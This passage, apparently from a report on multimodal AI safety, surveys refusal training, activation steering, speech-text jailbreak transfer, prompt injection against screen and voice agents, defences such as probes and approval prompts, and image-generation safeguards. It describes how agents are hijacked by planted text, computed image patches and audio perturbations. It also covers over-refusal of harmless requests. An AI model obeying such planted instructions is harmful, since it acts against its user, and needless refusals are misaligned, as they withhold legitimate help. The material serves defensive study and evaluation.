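With a picture attached, the trained version refused 66 percentage points more of the harmful requests and 67 points more of the harmless ones. Its d′ score, which measures how well it separates the two kinds of request, was 1.10, against 1.12 for the other version. On this test, the training made the model stricter but no better at recognising harm. The harmless requests were chosen because they sound risky, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. The test is also weak evidence about how the model handles harmful pictures, which VLGuard was designed for.

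Safety fine-tuning can make a model safer without making it refuse many more harmless requests. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,400 examples built from 700 photographs. They paired each photograph with one harmless question and one that was harmful only in combination with the picture. Safe answers to such combinations rose from 26.3% to 69.5%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.2% to 7.0%. Pragma-VL, a much more elaborate method that used reinforcement learning, reached about 60% safe answers but refused about 42% of the harmless requests.

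The pairs plausibly explain the smaller side effects, since a model can't solve them by refusing whenever it sees a certain kind of photograph. But Lee and colleagues built their examples specifically for this type of harm, so the comparison doesn't show that their training is better in general. They also warn that models with similar scores can differ greatly in how easily someone could undo their training.

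### Corrections while the model runs

Harmful images and recordings are harder to collect than harmful text, so a fix that needs only text would be valuable. D'Incà and colleagues built one called MARS, which corrects a model's activations at runtime without changing its weights. It first subtracts the average activation for plain coloured images, then measures the remainder along a refusal direction computed from text. Only if the result is positive, MARS pushes the activations further towards refusal as the model generates its first token.

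D'Incà and colleagues asked five models to caption harmless and harmful images. The table shows how often the models refused before and after the correction.

| Model | Harmful images | Harmless images |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% → 43.3% | 0.1% → 1.3% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% → 68.1% | 0.1% → 7.3% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2% → 70.4% | 0.5% → 10.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% → 78.5% | 0.1% → 2.2% |
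| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% → 51.1% | 0.1% → 0.6% |

MARS also increased refusals on video without using any video data. When harmful videos came with harmless-looking questions, Qwen3-VL's refusal rate rose from 28.8% to 88.2%, though InternVL 3.5's rose only from 4.7% to 11.9%. These results are strong evidence that refusals learned from text can apply to pictures, even when training includes no harmful pictures.

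On MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images, four models kept their scores, but Qwen3.5's score fell from 50.8% to 38.2%, partly because it refused ordinary questions. Without the subtraction step, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of the harmless images. SASA, a rival method that trains a classifier on harmful multimodal data, made Gemma 3 refuse 90.0% of the harmful images but also 71.1% of the harmless ones.

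A higher refusal rate for harmful images is not always an improvement. Someone may have a good reason to ask for a caption of a violent news photograph, and a blind user may have no other way to learn what it shows.

Other corrections work well on some models and poorly on others. When Yin and colleagues compared several on the same requests, subtracting the average image shift did best on Pixtral-12B and tied for best on LLaVA-1.5, but a typed instruction to ignore the image did best on Qwen2.5-VL. The shifts in LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B pointed in almost unrelated directions, and a correction computed on one did not work on the other. A company that changes its language model would therefore have to recompute the correction.

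Within one model, a single correction can also be too general to work well for every request. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, *Attention Misses Visual Risk* (2025) compared a single refusal direction with one adapted to each request. With the single direction applied at the last layer, 25.9% of attacks succeeded, compared with 8.3% for the adapted one.

### The alignment curse

Most of these repairs try to make a model treat pictures or speech more like text. That also has a drawback. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Curse*, argue that the more closely a model's internal states for speech match those for text, the more easily jailbreaks written for text will work when someone reads them aloud. ("Alignment" here means the match between modalities.)

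They express the mismatch as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is zero when they are identical. If the divergence between the internal states for speech and for text is at most δ, then

|P_speech(unsafe answer) − P_text(unsafe answer)| ≤ √(δ/2)

For δ = 0.02, the two probabilities can differ by at most 0.10. If a typed jailbreak works 84% of the time, its spoken version must work at least 74% of the time. The same limit applies to ordinary harmful requests. If a model answers 4% of the typed ones, it can answer at most 14% of the spoken ones. At δ = 2, the limit is 1, so the two probabilities can differ by any amount.

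Better transfer from text to other modalities carries over weaknesses as well as safety training. The clearest example is a chained voice assistant, which transcribes speech and passes the text to a language model. If the transcription is perfect, the model receives the same text whether a person types or talks, so every refusal and every jailbreak carries over from text to speech.

#### How far the data support it

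Chen and colleagues tested five omni models with 100 harmful requests. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how specifically and convincingly it complied. Plain requests averaged 0.04 in text and 0.05 in speech. Three existing text jailbreaks averaged 0.71 to 0.87 in text, and 0.45 to 0.70 when a speech generator read them out. The best spoken version scored higher than all four attacks designed for audio, which averaged 0.23 to 0.62.

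The spoken versions also worked on models they had not been written for. Chen and colleagues collected jailbreaks that had succeeded on Qwen3-Omni and played them to the other four models. Jailbreaks that used persuasive arguments were the most effective, averaging 0.71. An attacker can therefore prepare the wording on another model before trying it on a voice assistant that accepts no typed input.

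Text jailbreaks therefore carry over to speech. It is less clear whether a close internal match is the reason, because Chen and colleagues measured the divergence for these jailbreaks on only two models. The table compares their measurements with the largest difference the formula allows.

| Model and jailbreak | Divergence | Largest difference allowed | Score in text → speech | Difference found |
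|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, persuasion | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.84 → 0.75 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, automated strategy search | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.88 → 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, request disguised by formatting | 3.33 | no limit | 0.62 → 0.36 | 0.26 |
| InteractiveOmni, persuasion | 3.40 | no limit | 0.83 → 0.35 | 0.48 |
| InteractiveOmni, automated strategy search | 3.13 | no limit | 0.94 → 0.33 | 0.61 |
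| InteractiveOmni, request disguised by formatting | 3.37 | no limit | 0.68 → 0.21 | 0.47 |

The broad pattern fits, since jailbreaks lost much more of their effect on InteractiveOmni, where speech and text matched poorly, than on Qwen2.5-Omni. But on Qwen2.5-Omni, the disguised requests lost only slightly more of their effect than those from the automated search, although their divergence was 15 times as large. The disguise relies on punctuation and line breaks, which a speech generator can drop or garble, so it may lose some of its effect before the audio reaches the model.

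The divergence figures are also rough. Chen and colleagues compressed each vector to 15 numbers before comparing speech with text, which can hide differences, so the true divergence may be larger than they estimated. If it is, the formula guarantees less than the table suggests.

There is less evidence that a close match between speech and text carries safety from one to the other. Chen and colleagues derived the limit for refusals but did not test whether stronger refusals in text would lead to stronger refusals in speech. On Qwen2.5-Omni, plain harmful requests had a low divergence and low scores in both forms, as the theory predicts. Foo and Lee computed a direction from text and applied it to speech in the same model, and their result also suggests that safety can carry over. But the limit offers no protection against a recording with a computed signal, which can break the match.

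InteractiveOmni's refusals carried over from text to speech much better than jailbreaks did, which fits poorly with the idea that safety and weakness must spread together. Jailbreaks lost about half or more of their effect when spoken, but the model's scores for plain harmful requests were almost the same in speech (0.09) as in text (0.07). Chen and colleagues claim only that a close match is enough for transfer, not that transfer requires one, and these results suggest that ordinary refusals can carry over to speech without it.

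## From 2024: instructions planted in what an agent sees or hears

Prompt injection harms the user, and the danger grew when companies turned chat models into agents, which click, type, send messages and buy things for their users. Small print planted on a café menu might make a chatbot recommend the soup, but similar text can make an agent forward its user's email.

An attacker doesn't have to choose a victim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes an email with hidden instructions, sent to a thousand inboxes, that could take over any agent that summarises one of those inboxes. An agent is exposed if it can both read private data and act on the user's behalf.

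Refusal training offers limited protection because a planted instruction may ask for something ordinary. For example, a model that forwards last month's messages at a stranger's request is helping to steal them, even though the same action would be fine if the user had asked for it. The model therefore has to distinguish its user's instructions from what it sees or hears while doing the task.

### A stranger's comment on a library page

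Suppose a woman asks an agent to add the town library's Saturday closing time to her calendar. The agent opens the library's website and takes a screenshot. In the visitor comments below the opening hours, a stranger has written that AI assistants should name every calendar entry "Feed the ducks".

The encoder turns the whole screenshot into image tokens, which join the woman's typed request in one sequence, and the model uses the whole sequence to choose its next action. The image tokens don't label the hours as the library's or the comment as a stranger's, so the model has to infer this from the layout and wording, as a person would. If it gets this wrong, it finds the right closing time, opens the calendar and saves an entry called "Feed the ducks". The woman doesn't know why the entry has that name because she never saw the comment.

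A filter on her typed message receives only a harmless question about a library. The comment reaches the model as pixels, so a text filter can't search it. Optical character recognition could recover the comment in this case, but it would also recover the text of every menu, advert and button on the screen. Many of those are instructions too, such as "enter your postcode to continue", and the agent has to follow some of them to finish its work. If the attacker uses a computed perturbation instead of writing, there may be no words to recover.

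### The first planted images and sounds

The idea predates screen-reading agents. In *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) attacked two open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT, through pictures and recordings that an innocent user might ask about. They first added the instruction as plain writing or speech, which failed on both models. They then used the models' weights to compute perturbations.

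Some of these forced a fixed reply. When a user asked PandaGPT to describe one doctored recording, it answered with a phishing message. Others made the model state the attacker's instruction in its first answer. A chatbot's earlier answers form part of its later input:

input for question 2 = question 1 + answer 1 + question 2

The model therefore kept following an instruction that seemed to be its own. LLaVA talked like a pirate, and PandaGPT kept mentioning Italy. They could still discuss the picture or the sound, so the conversation would have seemed fairly normal.

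Bagdasaryan and colleagues called these examples proofs of concept and gave no success rates. They hadn't tried to hide the changes, and the user could read the planted instruction in the first answer. But the examples showed that cutting a chatbot off from the internet doesn't make it safe, because the user may upload a malicious picture from an email. Simply writing the instruction in the image had failed, but the researchers thought it might work on models that had learned to read text in images, which commercial models could soon do well.

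### Agents that operate a computer

In October 2024, Anthropic introduced computer use, which lets its model Claude operate a computer by looking at screenshots. Anthropic had trained the model on examples of prompt injection, but its guidance, which Willison quoted at the time, still recommended that developers run the agent on a dedicated virtual machine (a simulated computer separate from the real one), limit its access to sensitive data and the internet, and have a person oversee sensitive tasks.

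*VPI-Bench* (2025) planted visible instructions on five platforms and measured how often agents attempted and completed the planted task. On Amazon, Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted it 5.6% of the time and completed it 4.4% of the time. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted it 47.8% of the time and completed it 31.7% of the time. Agents that worked through a browser did worse, typically attempting the task every time on Amazon, Booking and the BBC.

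A failed attempt is poor evidence of safety, because a more capable agent might succeed. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found the same gap when they put small computed patches on the screens of open agents in 600 cases. The patches produced the intended model output 84.5% of the time, but had the intended effect on the computer in only 20.3% of cases. To have that effect, software has to turn the model's output into a valid command, and the command has to work.

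An outsider can seldom alter a whole page but may well control part of one. *MIRAGE* (2026) confines its attacks to places such as advertising slots and the blocks of a shopping page that a merchant fills in. By its strictest measure, an attack succeeds only if the agent chooses both the action and the button that the attacker wanted.

### Rates for models of 2026

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures for its own models. Its February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, as reported by VentureBeat, show that the success of attacks using planted instructions depended heavily on where the agent worked. In a restricted coding environment, 200 attempts all failed. On a graphical screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

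Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, covers two tests of agents that use a screen. In the computer-use test, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, using attacks it had optimised directly against those scenarios. The browser test used attacks by professional red teamers, with ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when the models reasoned before acting, followed in brackets by the number of scenarios with at least one success.

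| Model | Computer use, no safeguards | Computer use, with probes | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14% (7) | 5.11% (8) | 31.5% (81) | 0.08% (1) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.82% (4) | 0.46% (3) | 29.7% (71) | 0% (0) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25% (4) | 1.46% (4) | 0.93% (9) | 0% (0) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.54% (1) | 0.25% (1) | 3.70% (11) | 0% (0) |

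Probes check incoming material for planted instructions before the model acts on it. Auto mode adds a classifier that checks the agent's actions and can block dangerous ones. Those figures describe the model alone, whereas customers always use the browser product with safeguards.

A model's resistance to attacks in one setting is a poor guide to its resistance in another. Mythos 5 resisted attacks well in computer use, but nearly a third of the browser attacks succeeded against it, while Sonnet 5 did better in the browser. The browser test also mixes attacks in screenshots with attacks in page text, so it can't show whether models are more vulnerable to images than to text.

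The Decoder set the zero for Opus 5 against OpenAI's admission, the previous December, that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Both can be right. If 2.3% of all situations were vulnerable, a test of 129 would still miss every one of them about 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.023)^129 ≈ 0.05

The test is therefore good evidence that these safeguards stop most known attacks, and weaker evidence about situations unlike the 129.

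#### A comparison across companies

Gray Swan also runs a benchmark of planted instructions, which it developed with British and American government AI institutes and several AI companies. People wrote the attacks in public competitions, and Gray Swan kept those that worked on many models. On the edition that Anthropic reported in July, attackers succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time when given one attempt and 20.0% of the time when given 15. For Opus 5, the rates were 0.2% and 2.0%.

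By September, Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and about 670 attacks. The same Opus 5 model now had a rate of 4.8% after 15 attempts. The newer Fable 5.1 had the lowest rate, at 1.0%. Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, at 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%, according to Anthropic's Fable card. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special defences against injection. It tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards.

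Fable 5.1's remaining failures were mostly in computer use with a graphical screen. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 4.1% of the time there, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in other tool use.

### What a low rate means for a patient attacker

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

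With p = 1% and n = 100, this gives

P = 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

so an attack that fails 99 times in 100 will more likely than not get through. With p = 0.1%, a hundred attempts give about 9.5%.

Measured success rates rise more slowly than the formula predicts because, as with repeated audio jailbreaks, the attempts aren't independent. Anthropic reports that on an older Gray Swan benchmark, about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, as did 5–6% of adaptive attackers given 100 attempts. For Opus 4.6 on a graphical screen, the formula predicts almost certain success long before the 200th attempt, but in more than a fifth of cases the attacks had still failed after 200 attempts.

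The computer-use result for Opus 5 is the clearest case. A rate of 0.54% over 2,800 attempts is about 15 successes. If these had been spread at random, the formula predicts that the attacker would have broken about nine of the 14 scenarios. In fact, all 15 were in one scenario, where the rate was

15 / 200 = 7.5%

In the one scenario where attacks succeeded, an attacker needed about 13 attempts on average. In each of the other 13 scenarios, all 200 attempts failed. The average success rate of 0.54% doesn't reflect the results in either case, so a company that wants to use the agent needs to know whether its own task resembles the vulnerable scenario.

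Correlation between attempts doesn't reduce the expected number of victims when an attack goes to many people at once. To get that number, multiply the number of agents that encounter the attack by its average success rate. If a million agents read a page and 0.1% of them obey the planted instruction, there are 1,000 victims, even if the attacker never tries again.

Anthropic argues that its tests favour the attacker, since real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up an agent and risk detection each time they try. This is a fair point about a company's private agent, but it is less persuasive for a consumer product, because an attacker can subscribe and practise on their own account. The product's maker might notice the practice, but victims would see only the version of the attack that worked.

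### Instructions hidden in sound

A microphone picks up any nearby sound, so a stranger's sound can reach an agent without the user opening anything. Attackers can also use recordings. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered recordings that a user might later give to an assistant, for example to transcribe or summarise. They assumed that the attacker has the model's weights but doesn't know what the user will ask.

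The change sounds like the natural echo of a room. The researchers tested it on 13 models and six kinds of misbehaviour, ranging from refusing to help to misusing tools. Average success rates were between 79% and 96%, even with user requests that were not used to compute the attack. This is a large advance on the proofs of concept from 2023, which used obvious changes and only two models.

The attack also made commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure run web searches the user hadn't asked for, download files from the attacker's source and email out the user's information. The researchers could prepare the audio on their own computers because some companies publish the weights of their voice models or of closely related models. Attacks using computed images had also transferred best between near-copies of the same model. A company that publishes no such weights is probably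 harder to attack this way, but simpler methods could still work. The researchers reported the weakness to both companies.

Online meetings are another likely setting, since an AI note-taker receives audio from every participant. A participant could plant instructions without access to anyone else's computer. But the commercial tests covered voice agents, so the success rates may not apply to meeting software, which compresses sound and mixes several speakers.

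#### A second voice in the room

An attacker without access to the model's weights can add a command to the audio of a user's request. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) mixed a planted command into recordings of users' requests, using ten methods to keep people from noticing or understanding it. Some methods made the command inaudible, others made it resemble noise, and others left it audible but in a foreign language or a dialect.

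Researchers tested 11 agents on 2,160 recordings. Google's Gemini 3 Pro preview followed the planted command 69.1% of the time on average. The agents' tools were simulated, and the researchers warn that a tool call in such a test doesn't prove that a finished product would carry out the same action. But they got selected attacks to work on a commercial phone, the Doubao AI Smartphone, in trials with volunteers.

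A transcript filter can miss computed signals. It also has trouble with planted commands from a second voice, because the transcript may include the command without showing who gave it.

*Piggybacking on Perception* also presents a defence that separates overlapping sounds and checks whether the command comes from the same speaker as the rest of the request. It doesn't need a stored sample of the user's voice, and it detected attacks with up to 96% accuracy. False alarms became more common when many people were talking, and crowded places are also where a stranger is most likely to be within earshot. The check would probably help less with a doctored recording of a meeting, because the user may not be speaking in it.

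### Defences for agents

#### Ranking the sources of instructions

Developers can train a model to put its developer's and user's instructions first and to treat everything on a web page or in a recording as information. In the browser test, the rate fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.7% for Opus 5 without added safeguards, so changes to the model itself can make a large difference.

The ranking depends on knowing where an instruction came from. This is easy when the user types and a stranger's words arrive in a separate file, but harder in a voice conversation, where both may come through one microphone. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft uses a technique called spotlighting to set untrusted input apart. Software can mark an entire email as untrusted, but a screenshot may show the user's own notes beside a stranger's advert, and marking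 the whole picture as untrusted would cover both.

Training also leaves some chance of failure. Anthropic writes in an engineering article that, because models are probabilistic, such methods only affect what an agent tends to do and don't limit what it could do.

#### Screening what comes in

Screening can work well, but how well depends on the screen. Before Opus 5, Anthropic tested its browser extension against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. With Claude Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards. The original safeguards reduced this only to 7.6%, while improved ones reduced it to 1.4%.

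The later computer-use figures are less encouraging. Probes cut the attack success rate for Opus 4.8 only from 7.14% to 5.11%, and the number of scenarios with a successful attack rose from seven to eight. The much better browser results came with auto mode, which also checks actions. The tests are too different to show how much of the improvement came from that extra check. Checking actions has an obvious advantage, though, because the classifier receives the same command to send an email however the attacker disguised the instruction, whether as a picture, an echo or something else.

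Anthropic says the probes and the action classifier fail independently. If each missed 10% of attacks, the pair would then miss only

0.10 × 0.10 = 1%

Separate positions in the system make this plausible but don't guarantee it. A routine-looking instruction, such as one to add a guest to a meeting, might get past both for the same reason.

#### Asking the user first

An agent can ask for approval before it pays, deletes or sends anything. This stops an attack even when the model has been fooled, as long as the user reads and understands the request. Someone who approves 50 harmless steps in a day may not look closely at the next one. Reviewing the agent's log afterwards is no easier, because a long task can leave hundreds of entries and the agent's final answer may not mention the harmful action.

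Automatic approval reduces this burden but also makes mistakes. Auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, catches about 83% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user wanted. Overeager actions are a different problem from prompt injection, but the missed cases suggest that such a classifier can't fully replace a person for high-stakes decisions.

#### Limiting what the agent can do

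The most dependable defence is to withhold abilities that the task doesn't require. The agent in the library example only needs to read one website and add one calendar entry. If the software gives it no access to email, no comment on the page can make it send a message.

Microsoft's FIDES uses information-flow control, a more flexible version of this idea. It tracks which data came from untrusted sources and applies fixed rules to what the agent may do with them. For example, a rule could stop an agent that has just read a stranger's web page from sending private files to a new address, even if instructions on the page have fooled the model.

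Strict limits make an agent less useful, because people want agents for tasks that combine private information with outside content, such as answering email or booking a trip. An agent that plans a holiday needs to read hotel websites, know the family's dates and pay a deposit. Its designer can still cap the payment, restrict it to the chosen hotel and ask the user to confirm it, which limits the damage if the model follows a planted instruction.

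## From 2025: chat models that make and edit images

On March 25, 2025, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT users make images with GPT-4o itself. Before that, ChatGPT sent a written prompt to DALL·E 3, a separate image generator. The harm here comes from the images the model produces, rather than from instructions planted in its input, and the people harmed may never have used the product.

### What changed when the chat model could draw

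OpenAI named three abilities that set the new generator apart from DALL·E: it could alter photographs users supplied, make pictures that pass for photographs, and follow detailed instructions well enough to produce readable text and labelled diagrams.

Image editing matters most to people other than the user, because it can produce a false picture of a real, private person. A user with no skill can upload a photograph of a colleague and ask for a picture of her asleep at her desk. A generator that works only from words can draw the same scene, but the woman won't be a real person unless she is famous. Later models got better at preserving a person's likeness, which is useful both for restoring a family's wedding picture and for forgery. OpenAI's *Uus ChatGPT Images on kohal* (2025), the Estonian announcement of GPT-image-1.5, promised edits that leave details such as people's appearance intact.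 OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) advertises a model that is better at preserving the subjects of reference photos.

Earlier image generators often garbled text, which spoiled forged letters and made labelled diagrams useless. A generator that renders text correctly can put instructions in a picture, and a filter that checks only the chatbot's written answer will miss them. FigStep exploited the same gap on the input side by hiding harmful words in a picture sent to the model.

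The chat model's knowledge adds to the problem because the model can supply the content of a diagram, which the user of a stand-alone generator had to describe. Thinking mode, which arrived with Images 2.0 in April 2026, also searches the web and reasons about the request before it draws.

At launch, OpenAI's GPT-4o would not edit uploaded photographs of realistic-looking children or imitate the style of a living artist. But it would draw famous adults unless they opted out, whereas the company's earlier DALL·E had used technical blocks to prevent any picture of a public figure.

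### From the request to the finished picture

Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a colleague at the office and types "add handcuffs and a police officer". In ChatGPT, the chat model can refuse before it calls the image generator. If it doesn't refuse, the request goes through the checks that OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes.

The prompt check would probably let this request through, because asking for handcuffs and a police officer breaks no rule. A "safety reasoning model", a multimodal model trained to reason about the company's content rules, then checks the input and output. The uploaded photograph shows only a man at a desk. The model may detect an arrest in the finished picture, but nothing in the picture shows that the arrest never happened.

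This request is harmful only because it combines a real person's photograph with a false event. For Images 2.5, OpenAI began analyzing uploaded pictures together with the prompt to catch malicious edits.

A fourth safeguard is to review conversations after they happen. Automated systems and human reviewers look for biological misuse, and OpenAI may suspend an account that shows a pattern of it. This can't stop the first picture, but it can detect someone who spreads a project over 30 innocent-looking requests. OpenAI also adds signed metadata and an invisible watermark to its pictures, which help people identify the pictures later but don't prevent anyone from making them.

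### How many forbidden pictures the checks caught

OpenAI tested Images 2.0 with prompts designed to produce pictures that break its rules. A grading model judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus to decide whether it was a violation. OpenAI then assessed whether the prompt check and the image check would each have caught each violation. The table gives the results for standard and thinking modes.

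| | Standard | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violations | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image check | 598 | 357 |
| Caught by the prompt check | 529 | 222 |
| Caught by the prompt check only | 60 | 49 |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |

In standard mode, recall for the two checks together was

(598 + 60) / 685 = 96.1%

The image check caught 598 pictures and missed 87. The prompt check caught 60 of those 87, more than two thirds.

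The prompt check on its own missed 156 of the 685 violations. If the two checks' errors were independent, the number missed by both would be about

685 × (87/685) × (156/685) ≈ 20

In fact, 27 pictures got past both checks, seven more than expected if the checks' errors were independent. The errors therefore overlap somewhat, though the gap is barely more than chance could produce. In thinking mode, 58 pictures got past both, against an expected 56. On these prompts, then, reading the request and looking at the picture were nearly independent safeguards.

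Thinking mode produced far fewer violations than standard mode because OpenAI had trained it to turn a harmful request into a safe picture. The checks caught only 87.5% of the violations it did produce, probably because the model had already dealt with the obvious cases and left the harder ones. Violations that both checks missed made up almost the same share of all pictures in each mode, 0.87% in standard mode and 0.84% in thinking mode, although thinking mode would have looked much worse if judged only by the share of violations caught.

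All these figures depend on the grading model. If it misses a certain kind of violation, the picture counts as safe, whatever the checks do. The grader and the image check both use automated reasoning to apply OpenAI's rules, so they may well miss some of the same violations, and the true number of misses could be higher than 27.

#### Images 2.5 and 2.6

OpenAI published the card for Images 2.5 on September 8, 2026. It covers two models, Sunburst and Flare, and compares them with Images 2.0 on one set of hostile prompts. The table shows how often an unsafe picture would have reached the user, overall and for some categories.

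| Prompts | Images 2.0 | 2.5 Sunburst | 2.5 Flare |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.64% | 1.09% | 1.41% |
| Sexual | 2.07% | 0.52% | 1.04% |
| Violence and gore | 1.93% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 2.56% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Political | 1.06% | 0.35% | 0.71% |
| Wrongdoing | 2.45% | 2.86% | 3.27% |

Most of the rates fell, but none of the differences from Images 2.0 is statistically significant. The samples are small. The extremism results, for example, are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts, in which one picture accounts for 2.56%. The results suggest that Images 2.5 did no worse than Images 2.0 on this test and may have done slightly better.

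Images 2.0 scored 1.64% in this card, nearly twice the 0.87% calculated from its own card. The two cards report different evaluations, so readers can compare models only within the same card.

The results also show that Sunburst relied on the safeguards around the model much more for sexual prompts than for political ones. With political prompts, it produced a safe picture 90.4% of the time, and the safeguards blocked 9.2%. With sexual prompts, it produced a safe picture only 10.4% of the time, and the safeguards blocked 89.1%. A company that left out these safeguards would therefore have little protection against sexual images.

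Images 2.6 followed on November 4, and OpenAI has published a system card for it too. The model makes short animations (GIFs), so the output check has to cover movement as well as still images.

#### Why nobody can multiply these rates by traffic

People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), up from 3 billion in September. It is tempting to multiply this by 1.09% and announce 44 million forbidden pictures a week. That would be wrong, because OpenAI wrote every prompt in the test to provoke a violation, and most people want a birthday card or a logo. A better estimate needs another factor:

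unsafe pictures shown = all requests × share that are hostile × failure rate

If one request in 10,000 resembled the test prompts, the result would be

4,000,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.0109 ≈ 4,400 a week

and if one in 1,000 did, it would be about 44,000. Neither system card gives the share of hostile requests, so the true number could lie well outside this range.

The failure rate also changes after the test, because people invent new attacks and share the ones that work. In June 2026, researchers at the British security company Mindgard got graphic and sexualised pictures from ChatGPT by slightly altering a widely circulated prompt, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake … Images*. OpenAI added protections against similar requests after the BBC contacted it.

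### Biological risk from a picture

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to test models for risks of severe harm. When GPT-4o gained image output in 2025, the company relied on its earlier tests of the model and ran no new ones under the framework. A year later, it took the risk from images more seriously.

The framework covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI saw no evidence of meaningful risk from Images 2.0 in cyberattacks or self-improvement, since an image model can't write and run code. For biology, OpenAI asked the model for pictures, such as infographics, that might help a beginner make a dangerous substance, and had a bioweapons expert examine the results. In a limited number of cases, the expert judged the pictures accurate enough that they could help a beginner.

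This was enough for OpenAI to apply the safeguards it uses for models with "High" capability in biology, although it did not conclude that Images 2.0 had reached that level. The precaution makes sense, because a chatbot's refusal to write out a procedure does little good if the same company's image model will draw it with labels.

The main safeguard is a version of OpenAI's biological rules written for images. The safety reasoning model applies it to input and output pictures, and generation stops if the model detects a violation. On a set of 772 pictures in this risk category, OpenAI found recall and precision comparable to its text filters. It didn't publish either figure, so outsiders can't work out how many such pictures would get through, although they can for the general test.

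OpenAI tested Images 2.5 on the biology and cybersecurity questions it already used for language models. Because the model answers in pictures, OpenAI told it to generate an image with its reasoning written in one part and its final answer in another. Graders scored only the final answer, using the usual criteria. Neither Sunburst nor Flare reached the High threshold in either area, but OpenAI still kept the biological safeguards.

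This method lets evaluators compare an image model's knowledge with a text model's, and it corrected an assumption in the earlier card, which had dismissed cyber risk without such a test. But a model could fail the questions because it reasons badly in pictures and still do what worried the expert, which is to draw one accurate diagram of something it had seen in training. The expert's review came closer to measuring that danger, though it would be more useful if OpenAI had said how many pictures the expert looked at and how many were accurate.

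### Sexualised pictures of real people and children

Sexual images of children are the most serious form of this misuse, and AI has increased their number. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF, 2026), a British charity that finds such material and has it taken down, assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos from 2025 as realistic child sexual abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. The count covers only items that analysts found and assessed, and AI-generated material is still a small part of all reports to the charity.

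The older way to detect child sexual abuse images is to compare uploads with a database of known ones. For GPT-4o, OpenAI did this with a tool from the child-protection organisation Thorn, banned users whose uploads matched, and reported them to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Newly generated images aren't in the database, so OpenAI also added classifiers that estimate what an image shows.

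One OpenAI classifier sorts uploaded photographs by whether they contain a realistic child, a realistic adult or neither. In a test on nearly 4,000 pictures, its recall for children was 97% and its precision was 80%. It missed about 33 of the 1,113 pictures of children and wrongly labelled about 270 other pictures as children. Many of those were probably of young-looking adults, since the classifier recognised only 78% of the adults as adults. OpenAI had tuned it to err towards labelling adults as children, which can stop an adult from editing a photograph but does far less harm than letting a child's picture through.

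Figures like these are rare. Possessing abuse images is a crime in most countries, so outside researchers can't simply collect a test set and check a company's filter. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety and Transparency*, write that platforms have depended on fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers to find previously unidentified abuse images. They were responding to a detection tool that OpenAI released in November 2026 and presented in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. The tool's model card (OpenAI, 2026) covers results in live use and for different demographic groups. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that other platforms can use a classifier much better once they know how it performs.

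#### Grok

Much of the largest known episode resulted from how the product worked, so better classifiers would not have prevented it. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. In late December 2025, X made it easy for users to have Grok edit pictures that other people had posted. Many asked it to put women into bikinis or transparent clothes, and Grok posted the results publicly, often under the woman's own photograph.

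The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok produced in the 11 days from December 29. From this it estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group did not look at the prompts, so its estimate includes images of invented people as well as edited photographs of real ones.

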